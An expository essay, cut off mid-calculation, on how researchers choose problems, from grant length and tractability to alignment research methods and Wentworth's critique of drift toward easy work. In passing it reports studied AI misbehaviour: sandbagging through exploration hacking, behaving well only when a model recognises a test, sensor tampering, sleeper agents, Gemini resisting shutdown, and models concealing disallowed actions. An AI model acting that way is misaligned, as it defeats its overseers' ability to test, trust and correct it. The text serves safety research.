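In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and the NIH advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant came up for renewal. The method worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

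Most people with that deadline would probably have picked one of the other two projects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), which examines whether a longer deadline changes what scientists do. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, usually appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is also more lenient than its second, ending about 16% of appointments compared with 28%.

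The study began with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly relied on grants such as the NIH's. Azoulay and colleagues dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, and weighted the rest so that the groups had similar records before the appointments. The HHMI scientists then published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and almost twice as many in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their own earlier work.

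The two groups' output began to differ only four to five years after appointment. A scientist on a three-year grant would have had to apply for renewal before then, with few results from exploratory work.

HHMI picks people it expects to do well, so some of the difference may reflect their talent. Talent probably doesn't explain all of it, because choosing better scientists shouldn't produce more flops. A more serious difficulty is that HHMI scientists had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The programme also combined a long horizon with freedom and detailed feedback, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

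### Careers and grants

Reviewers may penalise unusual work even when they have plenty of time to judge it. NIH panels scored applications from HHMI scientists worse than those from the comparison group, although the HHMI scientists may have tried less hard because they already had funding. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises a 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues that avoids this problem by randomly assigning evaluators to research proposals. In the experiment, highly novel proposals received lower scores.

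*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* connects such results to a 1991 theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The theory predicts that if an employer rewards only the easily measured part of a job, employees will shift their effort to it from the rest. A university can count a researcher's papers every year, but it can't measure the importance of their questions that way.

Even grants meant to counter this drift can go to well-studied topics. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH grants for exploratory and innovative research were about as concentrated on popular genes as the rest of the literature. Junior scientists who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were also less likely to go on to run their own laboratory.

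Lower citation counts don't explain that career penalty. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. Both findings may hold because citation counts include only projects that produced a paper. A doctoral student who spends three years on an obscure gene and finds nothing publishable doesn't lower the average, but may have to leave research.

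### Knowing more about tractability than importance

Even a researcher with a secure job, no deadline and no favourite tools might drift toward easy problems, because researchers can usually judge how hard a project is better than how much it matters. A pilot experiment can test whether a method works, but the importance of a result may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a researcher chooses among 100 candidate projects. The logarithm of each project's value is its importance plus its tractability. Across projects, these two quantities are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researcher sees only estimates of them, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2 for importance and 0.5 for tractability.

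1. **Shrink the estimates.** A careful (Bayesian) chooser knows that an extreme estimate is probably in part an error, and pulls it toward the average. The right multiplier is the true variance divided by the true variance plus the error variance. This gives 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2 for importance and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 for tractability.
2. **Find how much the shrunken estimates vary.** Their variances are 0.2² × 5 = 0.2 for importance and 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.8 for tractability. The total is 1.0, so the standard deviation of the combined score is also 1.0.
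3. **Pick the best.** The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen project has an expected log value of 2.5.
4. **Divide it up.** Importance supplies 20% of the variance and tractability 80%, so the pick has an expected importance of about 0.5 and an expected tractability of about 2.0.

Now suppose the researcher learns enough to cut the error in their importance estimates from 2 to 1. The multiplier and variance for importance both become 0.5, which raises the total variance to 1.3 and the standard deviation to 1.14. The best project now has an expected log value of 2.5 × 1.14, or about 2.9. Importance contributes about 1.1 of this (a share of 0.5 ÷ 1.3), and tractability contributes the other 1.8.

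The same method gives the results for two careless choosers:

| How the researcher chooses | Importance | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both estimates at face value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ignores importance | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Shrinks both estimates | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Shrinks both, with better information on importance | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The researcher who takes the estimates of importance and tractability at face value ends up with a perfectly balanced project but the worst result, because they keep choosing projects that only look important. Favoring tractable work can therefore be rational, and doesn't by itself prove that a field has made a mistake. A critic would have to show that researchers favor it more than the quality of their information justifies, or that choices that suit each researcher leave the group worse off, as in the gem game.

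The table can also be used to estimate how much time is worth spending on finding out what matters. With natural logarithms, the unrounded gain of 0.35 makes a typical pick about 1.4 times as valuable. If a researcher's output is proportional to the time they spend on the project, they could use up to about 30% of their time to investigate and still produce at least as much value. For a one-year project that is three and a half months, close to the three months that Alon makes new members of his group wait.

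Halving the error would take four independent estimates of each project's importance, each as noisy as the original. Asking three colleagues for their estimates won't achieve this if they all read the same papers and share the same mistakes. The illustration also assumes that tractability is fairly easy to judge, but Capecchi's reviewers got it badly wrong. If the error were 2 for both importance and tractability, the tilt toward easy problems would disappear, and the best pick would score about 0.8 on each.

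### Soluble problems and useful proxies

Medawar thought good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. He was right that importance is not enough if nobody can make progress on the problem. But researchers who drift reverse his rule by choosing the easiest problem that seems important enough. This leads to problems that matter little, like Medawar's example of the spotted sea urchin eggs.

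Work with no obvious importance can also turn out to matter. Much of the importance of HSP70, a human gene that responds to heat, became clear only after scientists had studied its basic biology outside medicine. The gene belongs to a network that keeps proteins in working order, and the failure of that process is a feature of ageing. Stoeger and colleagues use the example to argue for studying neglected genes, so it supports following curiosity more than staying with popular topics.

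Sometimes the best way to reach a hard problem is through a proxy problem, an easier one that researchers study in its place in the hope that progress will carry over. Genetics suggests four conditions for doing this legitimately:

1. **There is a specific reason to expect progress to carry over.** Mice and humans inherited many genes from a common ancestor, and these often still do similar jobs. Research on other organisms did help scientists discover human genes.
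2. **The proxy keeps the part that makes the real problem hard.** A mouse is no help with a gene that only humans have, and scientists have studied such genes less.
3. **Someone checks the carry-over.** A scientist might defend further work on a medium-value gene by saying that it could prove crucial in a related disease. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this and found that such genes were only slightly more likely to be breakthroughs in a related disease than low-value genes were.
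4. **The researchers decide in advance what would make them stop.** Seventeen years passed between the first moderate evidence for APOA1 in Tangier disease and the discovery of the real cause. A group that had agreed to look at other genes after, say, three years without a stronger link would have had a reason to start looking in 1985.

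## How do alignment researchers decide what to work on?

Some alignment researchers start from a harm they want to prevent, and others from an experiment they could run this week. Several have published their methods as step-by-step advice. Nobody appears to have compared the methods in a controlled study, so the case for each depends on its author's arguments and experience.

### Working backward from a harm

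Some researchers choose a problem by working backward from a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause harm. They ask what would have to be true for the harm not to happen, then focus their research on a condition that nobody can yet establish.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, turned this into a procedure in its alignment agenda of May 2025. Its researchers take a proposed way of aligning AI and sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that the resulting system would be safe. Every claim without good support is a candidate problem. Their first example is debate, a training game whose rules are meant to make honest, accurate answers the winning strategy. A developer who used it would have to defend four claims:

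1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers.
3. The systems behave much the same after release as they did in training.
4. Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

Claim 1 could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying behaviour that training would reinforce. To test for this, UK AISI suggests freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. The researcher has now narrowed the original catastrophe down to a question that a small team could work on.

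Claim 4 has a less obvious gap. One wrong answer in 1,000 may do little damage if the errors are random, but a capable model might choose which question to get wrong.

UK AISI works this way because the value of one alignment project often depends on what other people are doing. Because these connections are hard to see, researchers default to problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. A safety case makes the connections explicit and sets out what researchers can assume when working on each subproblem, so different groups can work in parallel.

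The method's usefulness depends on the proposal it starts from. One reader of the agenda didn't expect debate to work but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. They also worried that some subproblems, such as correcting for systematic human error, could grow as large as the whole alignment problem. UK AISI says that many problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on.

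Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to aim for a nearly complete explanation of them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team now chooses a "North Star", a stepping-stone towards safe advanced AI, and then checks its progress with a proxy task that it can attempt on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, broadly welcomes the approach but warns that the harder a team optimises a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. Google DeepMind's own example of this drift is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now".

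A more basic objection is that important discoveries are hard to plan. Darwin couldn't have said what the theory of evolution would be good for before he had the theory. The Google DeepMind team accepts that this may be a real drawback of their approach, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. They recommend less of it than researchers do now, because they expect researchers to spend too much time on work they enjoy. As a compromise, they suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, aiming for a promising sign within about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that the findings help with.

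### Looking for a story in which it fails

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also starts from a harm but doesn't ask how likely it is. He described his approach in "My research methodology", a post that LessWrong dates to March 2021. He wants a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He works in a loop:

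1. Propose an algorithm, even a vague one.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment, or is too costly to compete with ordinary methods.
3. If a story holds up, repair the algorithm or replace it.
4. If no story turns up, specify the algorithm in more detail, which makes failures easier to find, and look again.
5. If every algorithm fails and no new ones come to mind, add detail to the stories and check whether they contradict themselves or known facts.

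The loop can end with a precise algorithm that has no known failure story, which somebody should then build and test. It can also end with a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which would at least show where the difficulty is.

Christiano gives the example of an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than the raters do, because it could find a plan that takes over the cameras and shows people pleasant but false footage. The obvious fix, giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed, may not work because the AI's knowledge of what happens off camera could be part of a model too complex for the assistants to take apart.

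Another repair restricts the AI to models of the world that people can understand. In Christiano's first story of how this could fail, the AI simulated the world atom by atom. He dropped that story after noticing that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, but a less extreme version survived.

The main attraction of worst-case analysis is speed, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, especially if the relevant AI system doesn't exist yet. An algorithm that works in the worst case should also work however future AI turns out. Christiano put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25 to 50%.

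The method's weakness is that nobody has defined "plausible". A critic could reject every proposal on the ground that training never fully controls what a network learns. Christiano answers that a story has to describe how something bad happens, but two careful people could still disagree about whether a given story counts. Researchers using the method may also discard a safeguard that would have worked in practice. Christiano wanted theoretical and applied work to proceed in parallel, and expected the applied work to become far larger.

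One of ARC's researchers has since described a plan that relies more on measurement. ARC hopes to track the structure that a model acquires during training, use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. As in Christiano's loop, researchers wouldn't have to wait for a failure to show up in tests, but this plan would produce a number, which is easier to check than a story.

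### Starting from an experiment

An interview from April 2024, *How I select alignment research projects* by Perez, Sleight and Balesni, makes the case for starting at the other end. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, told the other two that he sometimes starts from a problem and sometimes from a technique that seems to be working, and often switches between the two within a project. He thinks alignment researchers underrate the second approach, which he calls "bottom up". It goes roughly like this:

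1. Try the idea on a model for a few hours or a day.
2. Write a document of about two pages on the problem, why it matters, a possible solution and the experiments.
3. Send it to people who know the field, and ask for comments.
4. Decide whether to continue, and keep other promising projects in mind.

Perez sees it as a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day to give a result, or if the first one takes a month to set up. He makes exceptions for very good ideas. The most useful comment at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it fully succeeded.

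Talking to another researcher early can save months of work on a bad project. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes three trainees who decided to look for a general way to turn intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into exact mathematical ones. They hoped to apply it later to concepts that matter in alignment, such as agency. After some reading and a talk with another researcher, they concluded within days that the project was bad and chose again.

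Perez's fourth step guards against projects that make some progress but never produce a clear result. Such a project usually seems useful, so a researcher should ask instead whether it is better than the alternatives. Perez once hired contractors to write tests for undesirable traits such as seeking power, and each round took about a week. He then spent a weekend getting language models to write the tests and soon had hundreds. The results were so much more promising than his main project that he switched.

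A commenter called this approach a recipe for "very mediocre projects". If researchers pick whatever is quick and widely discussed, they will produce papers, but somebody else would probably have done the same work. Perez replied that his approach suits people who think some existing research agendas are promising and short of researchers, and that it is wrong for anyone who disagrees. Their underlying disagreement was about whether alignment has a greater shortage of ideas or of people to work on them.

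Perez says the pure bottom-up approach works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can tell them whether the direction makes sense. It is also poorly suited to conceptual questions. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which misaligned models would be worth building to study. This helped lead to "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that standard safety training failed to remove in some cases.

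### One worry, two projects

Researchers with the same worry, such as whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching, can choose different projects if they use different methods to decide what to work on.

A researcher who works backward writes out a threat model, for example that a model recognises a developer's tests, behaves well during them, and causes harm after release. The weak point is that the developer can't tell whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The matching North Star in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is to "make models believe they are not being tested". A suitable project is to build a tool that suppresses this recognition and then repeat the tests.

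Google DeepMind recounts how Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that correlated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the pattern may have changed the model in other ways, so the 8% is not a clean measure of how it would behave unobserved.

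A researcher working bottom-up might spend an afternoon asking a model whether various prompts come from a test or from a real user. If the answers look interesting, the researcher writes a set of questions to measure how well models can tell the difference. Perez began a small project on models' awareness of their situation in much this way, without first ranking the topic against others.

The second project needs no access to the model's internal activity and could produce a result within days. But a model may recognise every test and behave the same regardless, so a high score wouldn't show that anything is wrong. The first project addresses the worry more directly but takes more work. That project could also start with the quicker measurement, because a tool for suppressing recognition is useless on a model that can't recognise tests.

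### Which step to do first

In "Touch reality as soon as possible" (LessWrong, January 2023), Lawrence Chan urges new researchers to test their ideas early. Chan once spent several months trying to learn people's values with Bayesian neural networks, which are designed to track their own uncertainty, but nothing came of it. An engineer at the same research centre later found that many such algorithms, including the one Chan's group used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. A quick check at the start might have saved most of those months.

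Chan recommends finding whatever could make the project fail and testing it first, on a small example if possible. Parts that are difficult but not in doubt can wait, with a simple substitute in their place. Chan later acknowledged in an addition to the post that a method that works on a toy example often fails on a realistic one. By December 2024 Chan no longer actively recommended the post, because alignment research had become much more experimental and other people had given the same advice.

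Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, illustrates the reasoning with a hypothetical two-step project. Step A takes 10 days and succeeds 90% of the time, while step B takes 2 days and succeeds 40% of the time. The researcher learns whether a step has worked only after finishing it, and abandons the project if it hasn't.

| Order | First step | Second step, if the first succeeds | Expected days |
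|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 11.8 |
| B, then A | 2 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 6 |

The project has the same chance of success in either order, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. Starting with B takes less time on average because, if the project is going to fail, B usually shows this after two days, before anyone has spent ten on A. A researcher with a supply of similar projects would average about 33 days per success when starting with A (11.8 ÷ 0.36) and about 17 when starting with B (6 ÷ 0.36).

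In general, if the steps take times tA and tB and succeed with probabilities pA and pB, B should go first when

tB + pB × tA < tA + pA × tB

This rearranges to

(1 − pB) ÷ tB > (1 − pA) ÷ tA

The researcher should therefore start with B, which has a 30% chance of failure per day, compared with 1% for A. Sorting by this ratio gives the shortest expected time for any number of independent steps, because swapping two neighbours doesn't change the expected time spent on the others. Steinhardt, however, thought that comparing the expected times of different orders became unmanageable with more than two steps.

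When it is a close call which of two tasks to do first, the answer depends on when failures become visible. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should go first if failures show up only at the end, but the hard one should go first if they can show up at any moment.

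Steinhardt also recommends a quick check of every risky step before completing any of them. If step B took 10 days instead of 2, a project that started with it would take 14 days on average. A half-day pilot that caught two thirds of the failures and never raised a false alarm would reduce the average to 10.5 days.

A failed step may rule out only one version of an idea. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have seen from his data within a couple of weeks. He now asks why each attempt failed before trying another.

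The rule orders the work inside a project but doesn't measure whether the project matters. A study of how models punctuate lists could have the same times and probabilities as a study of how they deceive people. Using the rule to choose between projects would favour those that give quick answers, which is one of the pressures toward easy problems. The rule also works only if the steps can be done in either order and researchers can estimate the probabilities. Steinhardt admits that he made up his own numbers.

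He offers his own career as evidence that the approach works. He made little progress for over a year before adopting it, and then completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes also contributed.

### Learning to choose

All these methods require judgement, such as deciding which claim is weakest or which result is interesting. Neel Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, calls this judgement research taste and argues that people mostly learn it. He compares this to training a neural network, which needs many examples with feedback. An experiment may give feedback within hours, but it may take months or years to find out whether a project was a good choice. Someone who finishes three projects a year has only 15 examples after five years, and luck will have affected some of those.

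Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests ways to learn more from each example. Researchers can write down what they expect and why, then review what they missed. Before asking a mentor which experiment to run, they can predict the answer. If the prediction is wrong, they can find out what the mentor knew and restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees with the summary.

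A mentor's opinion comes quickly, but it isn't evidence of how a project will turn out. A student who learns to predict a mentor's opinions perfectly will also learn the mentor's mistakes. Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) warns that many mentors have poor taste, or taste that suits another field. It also criticises a fashion for papers that make small improvements to one interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder. Nanda says he was involved in some of those papers.

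That guide, updated in September 2025, tells beginners to ignore taste at first. They should spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising. When they start choosing their own problems, they should set aside at least an hour and write down 20 or more ideas before judging them.

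This gives a beginner many more examples to learn from. It would be risky as a rule for a whole field, since some good projects produce no results for months. Capecchi's method for altering genes took four years, and might have been abandoned within the first few sprints.

### Lists of open problems

A researcher can also take a question from a published list. In Getzels's terms, a problem that someone else discovered then becomes a presented problem for the researcher, although nobody yet knows the solution.

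In August 2025 UK AISI published a list of research questions alongside the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. The list is sorted by academic discipline so that specialists from other fields can quickly find problems described in familiar terms. Entries summarise the problem and suggest reading. Some problems are almost fully formulated. For example, UK AISI asks for a test of how well models judge research advice, and for evidence that scores on the test don't simply rise with general progress in AI. Others, such as UK AISI's earlier request for a formal definition of honesty, leave most of the formulation to the researcher.

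Other lists follow different principles. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover a single field, with authors from companies such as Anthropic, non-profit organisations and universities. Google DeepMind arranges its December 2025 list by how interpretability could help, for instance by explaining why a model took a harmful action. The team had earlier investigated why Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down in a test. Reading the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and once the prompt said that shutdown came first, it always complied. (UK AISI also points applicants to lists by Anthropic and Redwood Research.)

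*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* maps research agendas instead of individual questions. It estimates how many people work on each agenda, such as 30 to 60 full-time researchers on pragmatic interpretability. These estimates help readers judge how neglected an agenda is, which a plain list of problems doesn't show.

Lists make it much easier for newcomers to start. UK AISI thinks ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only existing problems. A list can also speed up work on a new topic. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which they call emergent misalignment. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* counts 17 papers on the topic and says that a published agenda of open problems on it "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". But the finding was startling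 enough that many of those papers might have appeared without the agenda.

The same convenience can crowd out other problems. UK AISI's list has many questions about debate and related methods because its own team and collaborators have worked on them, and *Our priority research areas* warns readers not to treat more detail as a sign of importance. But an applicant with a deadline will still find it easier to write a proposal about a problem that comes with a summary and a reading list, much as biologists keep returning to genes they already have good tools to study.

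Specialists who list open problems, such as interpretability researchers, are well placed to say which problems in their field are hardest, but less well placed to say whether a newcomer should work in that field at all. A list sorted by discipline can also easily leave out problems that belong to no discipline. UK AISI invited proposals on questions missing from its list, but applicants had to formulate those problems themselves.

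## Has alignment research drifted toward what is easy to study?

Alignment research has probably drifted to some extent toward what is easy to study. John Wentworth, the field's best-known critic on this point, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival might depend on them. His argument explains how the field could have drifted but doesn't show how far it has. Interpretability is a good case for checking this because teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed course and published their reasons.

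### What Wentworth counts as hard

Wentworth takes the central charge as given. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their work would take hundreds of pages, and refers readers instead to his earlier posts and an essay by Nate Soares. Soares describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Safeguards that worked before the turn would probably fail, and Soares thinks most current research neglects this problem.

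Wentworth's own example is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. Christiano's story of the AI that shows people false camera footage illustrates this problem. If an AI can tamper with the sensors, its developers may never see a failure, so they can't correct it and try again. On this view, researchers working on the hardest problems don't get the feedback they usually learn from.

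Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One commenter pointed out that the lists Wentworth links to all differ, and that Christiano once listed 27 points on which he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. Most people must therefore be wrong about which problems are hard, and someone who refuses to be distracted from the ones they chose could spend years on an irrelevant problem. Another commenter objected to Wentworth's dismissal of debate, the training game in UK AISI's safety case. Theorists have described ways debate could fail in the worst case, but nobody has proved that a combination of imperfect methods can't work.

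### How easy work spreads

Most of the post explains how a field could drift even if everyone in it were honest. In its example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to another topic. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that Bob has produced something, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

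An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that each year 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that 10% of the people working on hard problems stay for another year, compared with 80% of those working on easy ones. The numbers eventually level off at 50 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 56 people, on hard problems and 50 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 250, on easy ones. Only 18% of researchers then work on hard problems, even though half of newcomers start on them. If longer grants allowed half of the people on hard problems to stay each year, that share would rise to 29%.

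The same thing would happen if the easy problems were the more valuable ones, as Wentworth acknowledges, so the model can't show that the outcome is a mistake. With longer grants, a funder who sees no results for three years can't easily tell a patient researcher from one who is stuck.

Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two safety experts. One thinks alignment is far too difficult to combine with racing. The other's views could be loosely interpreted as permitting it, and the company adopts them as its official position. Even a reviewer who disliked most of the post agreed that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

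Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, replied that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work also spreads best. Gao thought this had been true of AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale when it came out. AI progressed regardless, which suggests that a field can progress even if it admires the wrong papers for years, as long as somebody funds the unpopular ones.

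### Do newcomers flinch?

Wentworth argues that people also flinch away from hard problems before they have failed at them, which selection doesn't explain. His third character, Carol, wonders whether she could solve the sensor problem without trusting the sensors. She doesn't see where to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she might justify this by adding a simplifying assumption and claiming that the problem is impossible without it, or by saying that her work is only meant for near-term systems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

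In one workshop, people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You at the first attempt, and apparently they very reliably invented simplifying assumptions. This shows that puzzle solvers have the habit, but commenters disagreed about how common it is in alignment. One doubted that it happens much, since researchers gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. One who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety thought the vast majority did comfortable work, while another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. These estimates may differ because the two commenters know different people.

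Wentworth also makes the explanation nearly impossible to test. He says that someone who flinches will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if you argue them out of it. Any defence a researcher offers, even a correct one, then fits the theory.

In the comments, Wentworth gives a more useful account of his own conversations. When he explains why a line of research is insufficient, people usually agree but say that it may still form part of a larger solution. He thinks that fitting into a solution whose details they don't know is a demanding requirement, and that they have done no work to meet it, but he usually ends the conversation before saying so. A researcher can act on this by naming the larger solution, saying which part their project supplies, and asking whether that part would still be needed if the rest of the solution changed.

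### Is the easier work the wrong work?

Work on present models passes that test if dangerous future systems resemble them, which has become easier to believe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Researchers can now study concealment in systems that attempt it. However, somebody caught these cases, and Wentworth worries most about failures that nobody would see.

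Theoretical research can go wrong too. One commenter called theoretical work on idealised agents "a castle in the clouds", built on analogies with evolution and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. The same commenter thought the field's greatest mistake was waiting so long to experiment. Another guessed that stubborn loyalty to failing agendas had done about as much harm as the streetlight effect. Defenders answered that machine learning uses idealisations too, and that experiments on current models have produced few predictions about what matters most in a superintelligent system, such as whether it would resist control.

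Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, observed in 2017 that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. The comparison supports starting with experiments, but a boiler explosion was an obvious failure. Experiments are a much weaker guide to failures that look like success.

Another defence of easier work is that later AI systems can do the hard part. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the labs' best guess was to push human supervision as far as it would go and then use smarter AI systems to strengthen it. Under that plan, making the next few generations of models trustworthy would be very valuable, even if the methods stopped working on later models. But people would still need a way to tell whether an AI's answer to a hard problem was right, and the problem was hard because they had no such way.

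Much of this dispute is about how much time is left. One commenter argued that if powerful AI is five years away or less, researchers should work within current methods, because developers won't adopt a new approach quickly. Another expected steady work on easier problems to solve alignment eventually, but much too late. The answer therefore depends on both the deadline and whether solving alignment requires improving existing methods or finding an idea nobody has had yet.

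### Whom to recruit instead

Wentworth blames the drift mainly on recruitment. He thinks most newcomers arrive through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and that a typical science or engineering undergraduate doesn't know enough to start on the hard problems. He would recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, who know enough applied mathematics to notice when a problem resembles one they have seen and borrow the tools that worked there. He would also have them form a mostly separate community, like the one he saw at ILIAD, a theory conference.

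Figures from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, contradict part of this. Only about 20% of its participants over roughly four rounds were undergraduates, and about half of the people it accepts are working professionals. In one recent round, student groups were only the sixth-largest source of applicants. These figures cover one programme, and they don't show whether its participants choose hard problems.

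No one knows whether physicists would do better. One commenter asked if they make progress on the core problems or "just stare at the sheer cliff for longer". Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was ambivalent about Wentworth's praise. He considered research on debate vital and called sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, exciting. Physicists may also face the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured, since scientists who move far from their earlier work usually do worse at first. A separate community would protect physicists from the field's fashions but cut them off from people who could tell them what has already failed.

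A later reviewer thought 80% of the post was a complaint that the average researcher's taste differs from Wentworth's. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but questioned the goal, because people with good taste can also help by following their curiosity instead of aiming at the main problem.

### What the counts can show

Estimates of where people work give a rough check on these impressions. The *Shallow Review* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and its companion page, *Reverse engineering*, estimates that 100 to 200 work on finding the mechanisms inside neural networks. Even with the highest estimate for the first group and the lowest for the second, more people were pursuing the ambitious goal. The companion page also lists this work as aimed at the worst case, which would be surprising if interpretability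 researchers had all moved to modest problems.

But headcounts group researchers by their stated aims, and a researcher who wants to explain a whole network may spend all their time improving a convenient score. Detecting that kind of drift requires examining what the scores measure.

"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. It combined models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single capability score, then compared each safety benchmark with that score. Many were closely correlated with it, including TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Developers would raise their results on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model, so a safety researcher who raises them may have added little. Truthfulness still matters, but a project to improve it should show gains beyond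 what greater capability would bring anyway.

UK AISI has since asked for this kind of evidence in its 2025 list of research questions, and Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found many further faults. But a poor benchmark doesn't prove that its makers chose it for convenience, because a good measure of safety may be very hard to build.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron, the unit that produces one of these numbers, would have one recognisable job, but many seemed to have several unrelated jobs. The most famous of these, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated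 concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to unpack them. Suppose the activations at one point in the model form a list of 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder turns this into a list of 64,000, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original 4,000. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list will stand for one concept, such as boats. In a standard version, training minimises

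(difference between original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the entries' sizes)

where λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. This has the same form as Tikhonov's regularisation. Many lists of 64,000 numbers could rebuild the same 4,000, so the researchers add a preference for sparse ones to pick an answer. Nothing in the formula rewards entries for helping anybody detect a dangerous model.

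Researchers therefore needed other ways to judge the result. A common one was to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicted the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that the usual way of reporting this made the damage look small. An invented example shows why. Say the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt activations and 12.0 when researchers set the activations to zero. The share of "loss recovered" is

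(12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0) = 98%

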